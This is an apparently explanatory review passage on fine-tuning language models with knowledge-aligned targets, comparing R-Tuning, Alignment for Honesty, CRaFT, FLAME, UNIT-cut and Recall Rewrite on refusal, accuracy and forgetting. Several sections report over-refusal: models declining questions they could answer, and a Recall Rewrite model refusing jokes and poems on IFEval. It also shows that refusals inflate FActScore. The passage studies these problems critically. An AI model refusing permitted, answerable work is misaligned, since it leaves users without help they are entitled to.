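| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% | 35.4% |

A model trained on MaybeKnown facts scored 3.1 points higher than one trained on HighlyKnown facts. Most of that difference, 2.5 points, came from MaybeKnown questions, which make up about a quarter of the test set and on which the model scored 9.8 points higher.

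A likely reason is that the model learns little from a HighlyKnown example once it has learned the question format. A MaybeKnown example has a competing wrong answer, such as Belmopan for the capital of Toledo District. Training has to make the correct answer more likely than the wrong one, which may also teach the model to rely more on what it has stored about the subject. The experiment shows that MaybeKnown examples help but does not test this explanation.

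The training set does not need to contain only MaybeKnown facts. The natural mixture of all four grades did almost as well with early stopping, although it lost more accuracy in long training. A filter that keeps only facts the model gets right every time is too strict, because it would discard the most useful examples.

### Two early ways of writing the targets

The idea of changing targets to fit the model's knowledge predates these experiments. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They called the question certain if the two matched and uncertain if not. One answer is a noisy test. A question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time still has a 40% chance of being called uncertain.

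Their main method keeps the true answer in both groups. It then adds a question asking whether the model is sure, with "I am sure" or "I am unsure" as the target. The model still trains on unfamiliar facts, so this does not remove the cause of forgetting, although they trained for only one epoch. With this method, the model gives both an answer and a measure of confidence, so developers can decide later how much confidence to require.

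Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the true answers to uncertain questions with one of 16 expressions such as "The answer is unknown". They reported the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those questions, which allows the same calculation as for PaLM 2-S. The following results, on ParaRel (a set of factual questions) and MMLU, compare LLaMA 13B trained this way with a model trained on all the true answers.

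| Test questions | True answers: correct / wrong | Replacement: correct / wrong | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained domains | 66.5% / 33.5% | 38.3% / 5.7% | 1.02 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 41.8% / 58.2% | 23.0% / 7.2% | 0.37 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 43.0% / 57.0% | 24.4% / 18.1% | 0.48 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51.2% / 48.8% | 32.5% / 15.8% | 0.57 |

Replacement is a worse trade-off here than in PaLM 2-S. On the trained ParaRel domains, it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a correct answer does good.

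#### Three kinds of target in *Alignment for Honesty*

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, used ten sampled answers per question instead of one. They trained Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with three kinds of target:

- Absolute: a question counts as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. The target is then one of the model's own correct answers, and otherwise it is a refusal.
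- Confidence: the refusals are the same as in Absolute, but each known answer begins with a statement of confidence based on how many of the ten samples were right.
- Multisample: all ten samples become training examples, with a refusal in place of each wrong one.

The table gives a score for each side of this tradeoff, prudence first and over-conservativeness second. The prudence score is the share of refusals among questions that neither the original model nor the new one answers correctly. The over-conservativeness score is the share of refusals among questions that the original model answered correctly. Non-AmbigQA is a different question set from the one used for training. The last column gives refusals on 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known about.

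| Method | TriviaQA | Non-AmbigQA | 2023 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 33.8% / 12.5% | 19.8% / 5.0% | 28.9% |
| Absolute | 47.7% / 9.9% | 31.0% / 9.8% | 34.2% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% / 10.7% | 51.1% / 13.6% | 79.9% |
| Multisample | 67.7% / 15.9% | 64.7% / 24.4% | 86.2% |

Much of the difference between Absolute and Multisample comes from how likely the model must be to get a question right before it is trained to answer. Suppose it is right in 3 of 10 samples. Absolute trains it to answer. Multisample trains it on three correct answers and seven refusals, so the loss is lowest when it refuses with 70% probability, and a model that always outputs its most likely reply will refuse every time. The threshold for answering is therefore about 10% under Absolute and about 50% under Multisample. By the scoring rule $t/(1-t)$, a 10% threshold is appropriate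 if the penalty for a wrong answer is a ninth of the reward for a correct one, and a 50% threshold is appropriate if the penalty and reward are equal.

The threshold doesn't explain why Confidence did so much better than Absolute on the 2023 papers. Both methods use refusals as targets for the same questions and differ only in their targets for known questions. If the targets for unfamiliar questions alone determined the default reply, the two models should have refused about equally often. Perhaps stating a confidence before answering teaches the model to use information about its own reliability, but the experiment doesn't test this.

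Yang and colleagues also trained a model that differed from Absolute only in keeping the true answers as targets for unknown questions. On 1,000 questions that the original model had answered correctly, its accuracy fell to 87.7%, compared with 95.9% for Absolute. This is a fairly direct comparison of keeping the true answers and replacing them, and it agrees with the PaLM 2-S results.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

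Researchers say a model is over-refusing when it refuses questions it could answer. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which training on refusals lowered accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries. Zhu, Ma and colleagues propose two causes of over-refusal.

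One problem is that very similar questions can have opposite targets. A model may represent two questions about birthplaces in almost the same way, although it knows only one of the answers. If one target is a town and the other is "I don't know", part of what the model learns from the refusal will also apply to the question it can answer. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs in their training data, even when they counted only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

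The other cause is that the model changes during training. It may become able to answer a question it failed beforehand, but the target for that question remains a refusal. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the MMLU questions it knew best. The probability of the correct letter rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5. An increase does not mean that the model could now answer the question, so 69% overstates how many refusal targets had become wrong.

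The method, CRaFT, drops a refusal example if the model's chance of answering correctly rises during this trial run. It then keeps the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. The table compares CRaFT with ordinary labelling by correctness, again listing correct answers before wrong ones. The models tested on Natural Questions were trained on TriviaQA.

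| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% / 33.1% | 66.8% / 33.2% | 40.3% / 59.7% |
| Labels from correctness | 63.9% / 21.6% | 45.4% / 13.2% | 17.2% / 25.6% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% / 9.6% | 43.5% / 10.9% | 19.0% / 27.5% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal, but on MMLU it lowered correct answers by a further 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0 points. The model became more cautious, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Both methods also trained on four refusals for every answer, which could cause over-refusal by itself, so these losses are weak evidence of what a more balanced training set would do.

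Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which can add to the problem. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that training on knowledge refusals after safety training substantially reduced correct answers and general capability, whereas the reverse order preserved both.

#### Is a high refusal rate over-refusal?

Some released models decline questions very often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a knowledge graph, GPT-oss-20B declined 55.9% of the questions, GPT-5-Mini 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.4%. *KGHaluBench* describes this as over-abstaining that limits the models' usefulness. But these rates alone can't establish over-abstaining, because the models may have lacked the answers to most of the questions they declined.

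*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a better test. It asks each question once, allowing the model to refuse, then repeats the refused questions with an instruction to always answer. If many of the forced answers are right, the model was refusing questions it could answer. If only 16% were right, the rate estimated for PaLM 2-S, most refusals would be justified.

A model that often refuses can answer as many questions correctly as one that rarely does. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered 38.8% of the questions in *KGHaluBench* correctly, but Llama declined about 31% and got 30.0% wrong, while Gemma declined under 3% and got 58.7% wrong. Because these are different models, the comparison does not show what either would have scored with different training.

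### Transfer to new kinds of question

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. In their replacement experiment, LLaMA 13B answered 30.2% of questions from new ParaRel domains and 48.3% from new MMLU subjects. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 34.5% and 47.6% of them correctly. The share it answered was quite close to the share it had answered correctly, at least when the training and test questions came from different parts of the same dataset. The match was much weaker for LLaMA 7B, which answered only 13.0% of the new MMLU questions although it had answered 31.1% correctly before fine-tuning.

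Their models also refused nearly all questions that have no answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented creature. This test is much easier, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly and because an absurd question differs from a sensible one about an obscure person.

Results on different datasets are less encouraging. Yang and colleagues' Multisample model refused 24.4% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly on Non-AmbigQA, compared with 15.9% on TriviaQA. Zhu and colleagues' results on Natural Questions are worse. After CRaFT training, Llama 3 answered 46.5% of the questions and got 40.9% of those right. It had been right 40.3% of the time when it answered everything, so withholding half of its original answers at random would have done about as well.

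That comparison slightly understates the benefit of the refusals themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA also made Llama 3 worse at Natural Questions, with only 30.2% of its attempted answers correct. The refusals probably removed more wrong answers than right ones, but only enough to offset this decline. Llama 2 7B Chat did better, with its accuracy on attempted questions rising from 29.3% to 41.4% under CRaFT.

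Later papers mostly report poor transfer. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) found that supervised training for honesty often generalises badly. *KARL* reports that methods that prepare their training data in advance, including R-Tuning, either lose a lot of accuracy across domains or fail to reduce wrong answers. Both papers propose reinforcement learning methods as replacements, which gave the researchers a reason to look for weaknesses in supervised training, but the Natural Questions results also suggest poor transfer.

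The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the subject. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. Without this instruction in the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The R-Tuning replacement targets involved no such instruction, so training does not necessarily teach a model to refuse only when told to.

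### Labels that go out of date

Unlike a true answer, "I don't know" can be true for one model and false for another, and it can become false as a model trains. On ParaRel, LLaMA 13B correctly answered 41.5% of the questions from the trained domains before fine-tuning and 66.5% after training on true answers. The model trained on refusals correctly answered only 44.0%. It seems to have learned to refuse many questions that fine-tuning would have enabled it to answer. Some of the gain from training on true answers may come from learning which answers are common, but the model would still answer more questions correctly.

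The solved examples in SliCK's prompts reduce this problem. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead builds its labels from the model's internal beliefs to reduce both over-refusal and wrong answers.

Moving to a new base model creates a larger mismatch. The larger Gemma 3 models can recall far more facts than the smallest one, so refusal targets written for a small model would train a large one to refuse many questions it could answer. Developers who remove unfamiliar examples face a milder problem, because an old list would make them discard useful examples but wouldn't teach the model false refusals. In either case, developers need to test every training question again, which takes 170 answers per question with SliCK, ten with the method of Yang and colleagues, or one with R-Tuning.

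Tests of abstention can use outdated labels. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines a question as unknown if the model got it wrong before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model is then supposed to abstain, even if it now has the right answer. The prudence score avoids this by leaving out questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly.

### What developers report doing

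Meta describes a combination of these approaches in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Citing Gekhman and colleagues, Meta states that training after pre-training should teach the model to "know what it knows" and not add new facts. The developers had Llama 3 write questions about passages from the pre-training data, answer each question several times, and judge the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the developers trained the model to refuse the question.

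This procedure doesn't need labels from another model, because Llama 3's own answers determine the targets. Repeated sampling also makes it less likely that one chance error turns a known question into a refusal target. The procedure would probably produce a model that declines fairly often, as Llama 3.1 8B did in *KGHaluBench*, although that result doesn't separate the effect of these targets from the rest of its training. The refusal rates of GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 likewise don't show which targets or rewards their developers used.

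## Choosing targets for long answers

Replacing a long target with "I don't know" is usually wasteful, because most long answers mix claims the base model can recall with claims it can't. One answer in Open Assistant, a public collection of crowd-written conversations, describes dark matter as a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field and makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base version of Qwen 3 4B can recall all of this except the percentage. Keeping the answer as a target trains the model to state a figure it can't recall. A refusal would avoid that, but it would also train the model to leave out the claims it can recall.

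Removing every answer that contains an unfamiliar claim would also discard much of the training set. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,467 Open Assistant answers into 64,301 claims, or about 18.5 per answer. They classified only 13% of the claims as unknown to Qwen 3 4B, but about two-thirds of the answers contained at least one. Developers who want to keep these answers have to change their content.

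### Knowledge-aligned targets

Let $\mathcal{C}(R\mid P)$ be the set of claims that a model must supply from its own knowledge to give response $R$ to prompt $P$, and let $\mathcal{K}(M_{\text{base}})$ be the set of claims the base model knows. A target $R^*$ is knowledge-aligned if

$$\mathcal{C}(R^*\mid P)\subseteq\mathcal{K}(M_{\text{base}}).$$

In the dark matter example, $\mathcal{C}(R\mid P)$ has eight claims and the base model knows seven, so deleting the percentage makes the target knowledge-aligned. Claims that the prompt already states don't count, so a summary of a supplied passage requires little knowledge. The set also includes unstated requirements, such as knowing that a haiku has three lines.

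Checking a target against an encyclopedia doesn't establish whether it is knowledge-aligned, because an aligned target can repeat something false that the base model learned, and a true claim isn't aligned if the model can't recall it. Nobody can observe $\mathcal{K}(M_{\text{base}})$ directly, so every method of building aligned targets needs a practical test of what the model knows.

### Starting from the base model's own answer

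The simplest approach is to train the model on answers it wrote itself. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. For training, the base model wrote biographies of the same 500 people twice, once alone and once with retrieved documents. The documents raised the share of true claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. But the model fine-tuned on the more accurate biographies was slightly less accurate than the one fine-tuned on the others, with 35.7% true claims compared with 37.9%. It made about the same number of true claims per biography and two more false ones.

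A gap of two points on 183 test biographies is weak evidence, but a further experiment produced a much larger gap. Lin and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The model's accuracy fell to 23.5% when they trained it to prefer biographies written with documents over its own, and rose to 41.6% when they trained it to prefer its more accurate biographies over its less accurate ones.

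FLAME extends this idea to general instructions. A model first classifies each instruction by whether it calls for facts. If it does, the targets are ten answers sampled from the base model, prompted with up to five similar instructions and their human answers. For other instructions, such as a request for a story, the human answer remains the target. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the accuracy of biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. The average number of true claims per biography fell from 21.1 to 19.9, and the average number of false claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5. Accuracy did not improve on FAVA, another set of factual instructions.

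The weakness of this method is that a base model's answers also include guesses. If the model hasn't learned where someone was born, its ten answers may name several different towns, and FLAME trains on all of them. These claims are no better aligned with the model's knowledge than an unfamiliar claim in a human answer.

One remedy is to check the model's answer before training on it. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) removes incorrect fragments when the parts of an answer are independent. When each part depends on earlier ones, as in a calculation, it cuts the answer off at the first mistake and adds "Unsure from here".

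Becker and colleagues propose a related method, Evidence Rewrite. The base model writes an answer and then expands it to about twice the length. GPT-4o mini splits the expanded answer into claims, checks each one against five passages from Wikipedia, and writes a new answer using only the supported claims. If too few claims are supported, it writes a refusal. Kang and colleagues labelled a model's own text in a similar way to train conservative reward models, but in Evidence Rewrite the labels directly determine the SFT targets.

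Evidence Rewrite counts a claim as known if the base model wrote it and the evidence supports it. This test accepts lucky guesses and rejects true claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The method also leaves out any fact that the model learned but didn't write.

### Starting from the human answer

Editing the human answer preserves more of its content and style, but it requires testing whether the human-written claims are familiar to the base model.

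#### UNIT-cut

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, used the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each claim. At every token $x$, they take the model's most likely alternatives, and a separate model sorts these by whether they would preserve the meaning, contradict it, or do neither. With $M$ as the alternatives that preserve the meaning and $C$ as those that contradict it, the score for the token is

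$$\text{CCP}(x)=\frac{\sum_{x'\in M}P(x')}{\sum_{x'\in M\cup C}P(x')},$$

and the uncertainty of the whole claim $c$ is $1-\prod_{x\in c}\text{CCP}(x)$. CCP stands for claim-conditioned probability.

Suppose a model claims that Paris has a population of 2 million, and that for the number it gives "2" a probability of 0.5, "two" 0.1, "3" 0.3 and "over" 0.1. "2" and "two" mean the same thing, so their probabilities are added. The calculation ignores "over" because it is neutral, so the score is $0.6/0.9\approx0.67$. If every other token scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.33. The score thus reflects doubt about the population rather than the phrasing.

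UNIT-cut removes the claims whose uncertainty is above the 75th percentile for the dataset, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a new answer. This cutoff removes about a quarter of the claims however much the base model knows, so it could remove many claims that a large model can recall and keep many that a small model can't. Wu and colleagues chose the percentile for simplicity and note that developers can change it.

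The score also depends on the text before each token, which may reveal the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often complete a fact in its original passage but not recall it when asked directly. UNIT-cut would probably count many such facts as known.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using different amounts of LFRQA, a collection of long human answers to questions in seven domains. Removing uncertain claims made both models more accurate with every training set. With all of LFRQA, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5% for Llama and from 49.6% to 54.4% for Qwen. GPT-4o, which compared the answers without considering accuracy, judged both models' biographies less informative.

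The untreated data had already done damage after three epochs, although Gekhman and colleagues saw little harm from unfamiliar examples that early. The findings are compatible because Gekhman and colleagues measured the loss of known facts, while a biography of an obscure person mostly tests the model's guesses.

The UNIT-ref variant keeps the full answer and appends a list of the claims the model is unsure about. Readers then know what to check, but the target still contains the unfamiliar claims, as do the targets in the main R-Tuning method for short answers.

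#### Recall Rewrite

Becker and colleagues test each claim by asking the base model about it. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the human answer into claims and separates those that depend on factual, procedural or structural knowledge from those that don't, such as opinions.
2. For each knowledge-dependent claim, it writes five questions that try not to reveal the answer.
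3. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
4. GPT-5 mini removes the unknown claims from the human answer with as few other changes as possible. If too little remains, it substitutes a refusal.

Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the numbers of entailing and contradicting answers to question $j$. With the default settings, a claim counts as known if

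$$\bigl|\{j:e_j\ge1\}\bigr|\ge2\quad\text{and}\quad\bigl|\{j:d_j\ge1\}\bigr|\le2.$$

At least two of the five questions must produce an entailing answer, and at most two may produce a contradicting one. The minimum is two because a single question might give the answer away, and up to two contradictions are allowed because a vague question can have more than one right answer. This test is stricter than SliCK, which treats a fact as known if at least one of 170 answers is correct.

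All ten of Qwen's answers to the five questions about the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of matter gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. None of the questions produced an answer that entailed the claim, and all five produced answers that contradicted it, so the claim fails both conditions. Recall Rewrite deletes the sentence about the percentage even though the claim is true, because the method tests what the model can recall and not what is correct.

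The result can depend on how GPT-5 mini writes the questions. One human answer included the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of the ten answers entailed this, but three questions also produced an answer with the wrong city, so the claim failed. Nine of the ten answers had the right year. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed with only four entailing answers because the other six were unrelated rather than contradictory.

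Such mistakes seem fairly uncommon. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed for Qwen, 4.8% had at least six entailing answers. Another 19.2% had no contradicting answers, so the model may have learned some of them but answered too vaguely.

The decision to refuse is less reliable. GPT-5 mini turned 302 answers into refusals. In 114 of these cases, the test had removed at most a quarter of the knowledge-dependent claims, including seven cases where it had removed none. One of those seven was a logic puzzle about pizza that required no factual knowledge.

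### The four methods compared

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B for five epochs on each kind of target, using 3,468 Open Assistant prompts. They tested the models on biographies of 500 people and on 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark that covers subjects such as computing, finance and geography. Automated systems checked the claims in the biographies against Wikipedia and those in the WildHalu answers against Google results. The numbers of unsupported claims below are approximate because they are calculated from the reported shares and totals.

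| Training targets | WildHalu: share supported | Supported / unsupported claims | Refusals | Biographies: share supported | Supported / unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 76.6% | 8,059 / 2,460 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 / 9,000 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 / 2,920 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 / 9,830 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 8,111 / 1,880 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 / 6,140 | 3 |
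| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 / 1,950 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 / 5,000 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 / 1,160 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 / 2,000 | 252 |

FLAME did slightly worse than the human answers, although it had helped Llama 2 70B. A 4-billion-parameter model probably makes more mistakes in its own answers, so they would be worse targets. Evidence Rewrite did better than FLAME on both benchmarks, as expected if those mistakes were the problem.

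UNIT-cut has the best trade-off. It removed almost a third of the unsupported claims in biographies and about a quarter of those on WildHalu, and hardly changed the number of supported claims. Recall Rewrite produced the highest share of supported claims, but it lost about half of the supported claims in biographies and a quarter of those on WildHalu.

Whether Recall Rewrite is better than UNIT-cut depends on how harmful errors are. On biographies, Recall Rewrite produces about 2,480 fewer supported claims and 4,140 fewer unsupported ones, so it is better if a false claim does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good. On WildHalu, it produces about 1,950 fewer supported claims and 720 fewer unsupported ones, so the harm would have to be more than 2.7 times the good. Recall Rewrite therefore looks much better when most of the subjects are obscure.

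The results for OLMo 3 7B were similar. Recall Rewrite raised the supported share from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies. Refusals on biographies rose from 3 to 120, and supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. The developers' own OLMo model, after preference training and reinforcement learning on different data, had a lower supported share than the Recall Rewrite model on WildHalu (78.5%) but a higher one on biographies (51.8%), where it made 4,860 supported claims and refused 229 times.

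### How refusals raise FActScore

Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, the average share of supported claims per answer, but they count a refusal as fully supported. If a model refuses $r$ of $N$ prompts and $s_i$ is the supported share in each answer it does give, then

$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(r+\sum_{i\,\text{answered}}s_i\Bigr).$$

On biographies, Recall Rewrite scored 76.4%, compared with 34.1% for the model trained on human answers. However, a model that refused every prompt would score 100%, and Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals contribute $252/500=50.4$ points to its score, so the biographies it wrote averaged about 52%.

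If the model trained on human answers had refused to write biographies of 252 people chosen at random and answered the rest as before, its score would have been about 67%. Random refusals would therefore have produced 33 of the 42 points of improvement, without better answers or any ability to tell which people the model knew. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the higher score reflects a more conservative policy and does not mean better answers at equal coverage. Refusals hardly affect UNIT-cut's FActScore of 43.1%, because that model refused only three biographies.

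### Varying only the share of known claims

The four methods differ in answer length and number of refusals, as well as in how well their targets match the model's knowledge. To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the Recall Rewrite data. Each had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the knowledge-dependent claims in the answers were all known in one set, half known in another and all unknown in the third.

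| Known share of the claims | WildHalu: share supported | Supported claims | Refusals | Biographies: share supported | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 5,418 | 97 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 5,806 | 45 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 4,458 | 22 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

The model trained only on known claims was clearly the most accurate. This is the best evidence that unknown claims in long targets cause errors, since the other comparisons don't hold the number of refusals constant. But raising the proportion of known claims from 0% to 50% barely changed the share of supported claims. If that pattern is general, developers may have to remove most of the unknown claims before they see much benefit. Three training sets are too few to establish where the improvement begins.

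The comparison still has some gaps. Answers averaged 16.5 claims in the 100% set and 12.6 in the 0% set, because unknown claims are rarer. The researchers also didn't check whether the claims were true. Human-written answers contain mistakes, and a base model is probably less likely to recall a false claim than a true one, so the 100% set may have contained fewer errors. The experiment also covers only one base model and one dataset.

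#### Why the same refusals had different effects

All three models trained on the same 302 refusals, but the number of biographies they refused ranged from 4 to 214. Kang and colleagues' account of the default guess may explain this difference. In the 100% set, the answers contain no unfamiliar claims, so refusals are the main examples of how to respond when the model lacks knowledge. In the other two sets, many answers state unfamiliar details, and a model can match most of those answers better by guessing than by refusing.

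On biographies, most of Recall Rewrite's advantage in accuracy seems to come from its refusal targets rather than from a better test of individual claims. In a separate comparison, Becker and colleagues kept the default Recall Rewrite test but reduced the number of refusals in the training data from 302 to 100. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. UNIT-cut had a slightly higher supported share (45.1%) and many more supported claims (5,043 compared with 2,989). On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite still had a slightly higher supported share than UNIT-cut (82.8% compared with 81.2%).

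A stricter version of the test, which required both answers to entail the claim for at least three questions, kept 53.6% of the knowledge-dependent claims instead of 79.4%. With 100 refusals in training, it raised both the share and the number of supported claims in biographies but lowered both on WildHalu.

### Better knowledge or more caution?

Recall Rewrite only deletes content from the targets, so it can't add new facts to the model, but it could help the model make better use of the facts it already contains. Comparing the two Qwen models on the 248 people they both wrote biographies of is fairer than comparing their totals, because the people are the same.

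| Prompts that both models answered | Human answers: true / false claims per response | Recall Rewrite: true / false claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| WildHalu (444) | 17.1 / 4.5 (79% true) | 13.8 / 2.6 (84% true) |
| Biographies (248) | 14.7 / 15.6 (49% true) | 10.3 / 8.0 (56% true) |

Over all 500 people, the supported share rose by 20 points. About 12 of those points come from refusing to write about people the other model described badly, and the other 8 from more accurate biographies of people both models wrote about. On WildHalu, refusals account for about 3 points of the 8-point rise there.

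The more accurate answers are also shorter. If the difference were due only to deleted claims, the average biography would have lost 12 claims, 63% of them false. If the same number of claims had been deleted at random, about 51% of them would have been false. The model seems to leave out claims it is less likely to get right, but it also leaves out many true ones.

A few answers improved in a way that leaving out claims can't explain. Asked about Monocle3, the model trained on human answers described a brain implant for Parkinson's disease. The Recall Rewrite model correctly described software for analysing gene activity in single cells. It must have learned this in pre-training, since both models start from the same base. Other answers got worse, and Recall Rewrite produced more false claims on 22 biographies and 78 WildHalu prompts.

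#### Which subjects the model refuses

The Recall Rewrite model tended to refuse to describe people whom the model trained on human answers described less accurately. For the 252 people it refused to describe, only about 22% of the other model's claims were true, compared with 49% for the people both models described. One of the 252 was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the other model described as a Swedish singer. Only one of the other model's biographies of these people, that of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was mostly right, by a cut-off of 70% true claims.

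Refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. The other model was at least 70% right on 8 of the 55 refused subjects, and all 21 of its claims about one of them, the blood clot prevention drug Lovenox, were true.

UnknownBench tests refusals more directly by mixing answerable questions with unanswerable ones. Its three parts use false premises (FalseQA), invented concepts (NEC), and ordinary questions with some nouns replaced by invented concepts (RefuNQ). The refusal rates below follow from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

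| Test | Human answers: unanswerable / answerable questions refused | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable / answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% / 12% | 64% / 23% |
| NEC | 44% / 12% | 66% / 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% / 24% | 79% / 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse both answerable and unanswerable questions more often. The gap between the two refusal rates widened on NEC and RefuNQ but narrowed on FalseQA, so the model became much more cautious and only somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart. Some refusals of answerable questions may be appropriate, because a model with 4 billion parameters doesn't know every answer.

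Most of the measured gain therefore comes from caution, though the model tends to be cautious about subjects it knows little about. Greater caution doesn't have to eliminate as many true claims as it did here. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 4B refused 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 supported claims in the rest. Its training used far more data and more stages, so the comparison doesn't show what made the difference.

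### Effects on other tasks and the cost of probing

Recall Rewrite had little effect on general ability. The average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8% to 68.9%.

The largest drop, from 57.5% to 54.3%, was on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. On prompts where it gave no sign of refusing, it did as well as the model trained on human answers. The rewritten training data included refusals to tell a joke and to draw a cat in text characters, so these refusals come from mistaken refusal targets. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing a refusal as the target when the test has removed no claims.

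Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 83.6% to 81.3% without any refusals. The researchers attribute the drop to chance variation in training. The new model failed 102 problems that the old one had solved, and solved 71 that the old one had failed. This difference would be somewhat unlikely if both models were equally good, but only repeated training runs could show whether it was due to chance.

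Probing is also expensive. Processing 3,468 examples with GPT-5 mini cost about $44, so a million similar examples would cost roughly $12,700. The base model also has to give ten answers for every knowledge-dependent claim, or about 400,000 answers for this small dataset. Developers could reuse the claims and questions for another base model, but they would have to collect its answers, judge them and rewrite the targets again.

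## Training on unfamiliar facts with less forgetting

Developers may want a model to learn unfamiliar facts, or may lack the resources to find and remove them from the training data. The true answers then remain as targets, but developers can still limit forgetting by changing when training ends, which parameters it updates, what the loss penalises or the order of the examples. Several of these methods protect old facts only by keeping the model from learning new ones.

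### Early stopping

Early stopping prevented most of the forgetting in PaLM 2-S because training ended when the model had fitted few of its Unknown examples, as Gekhman and colleagues found. The method doesn't require developers to grade any facts, but the model learns few of the new ones.

Early stopping also requires one stopping point that suits the whole training set. Fine-tuning data usually mixes many tasks, and Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found in *mSFT* that accuracy peaks at different times for different tasks. They trained Qwen3 8B on ten datasets together and measured accuracy on each one every quarter of an epoch. Accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on AQUA-RAT, which contains algebra problems, and after 2.75 epochs on SciQ, which contains science questions. Stopping after two epochs would therefore be too late for AQUA-RAT and too early for SciQ.

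Dropping one dataset from training changes how the model learns from the others. When Koh and colleagues removed the first dataset to peak, the best stopping points of the other nine moved by an average of 0.91 epochs. Peaks recorded in a single trial run are therefore an unreliable guide to when to drop each dataset in a second run. The researchers instead drop the dataset that peaks first, return to the copy of the model saved at that point, continue training on the remaining data and repeat the process. Across six models, this raised average accuracy from 61.9% to 63.7%.

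The gain was only 0.7 points on science and knowledge questions, and the experiment didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar facts. The method also chooses each stopping point using only accuracy on that dataset's own validation questions, so it wouldn't detect if a model lost facts that those questions don't cover.

### Training only the attention layers

Freezing the feed-forward layers also keeps a model from learning new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of their small Qwen model, it scored 93.1% on held-out known facts but only 1.0% on the new ones.

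The held-out score matches the early peak of the fully trained model, so freezing preserves about as much as stopping at the best time, without developers having to find that time. However, the model learns the task slightly less well with freezing, reaching 94.6% accuracy on the Known training examples instead of 99.0%.

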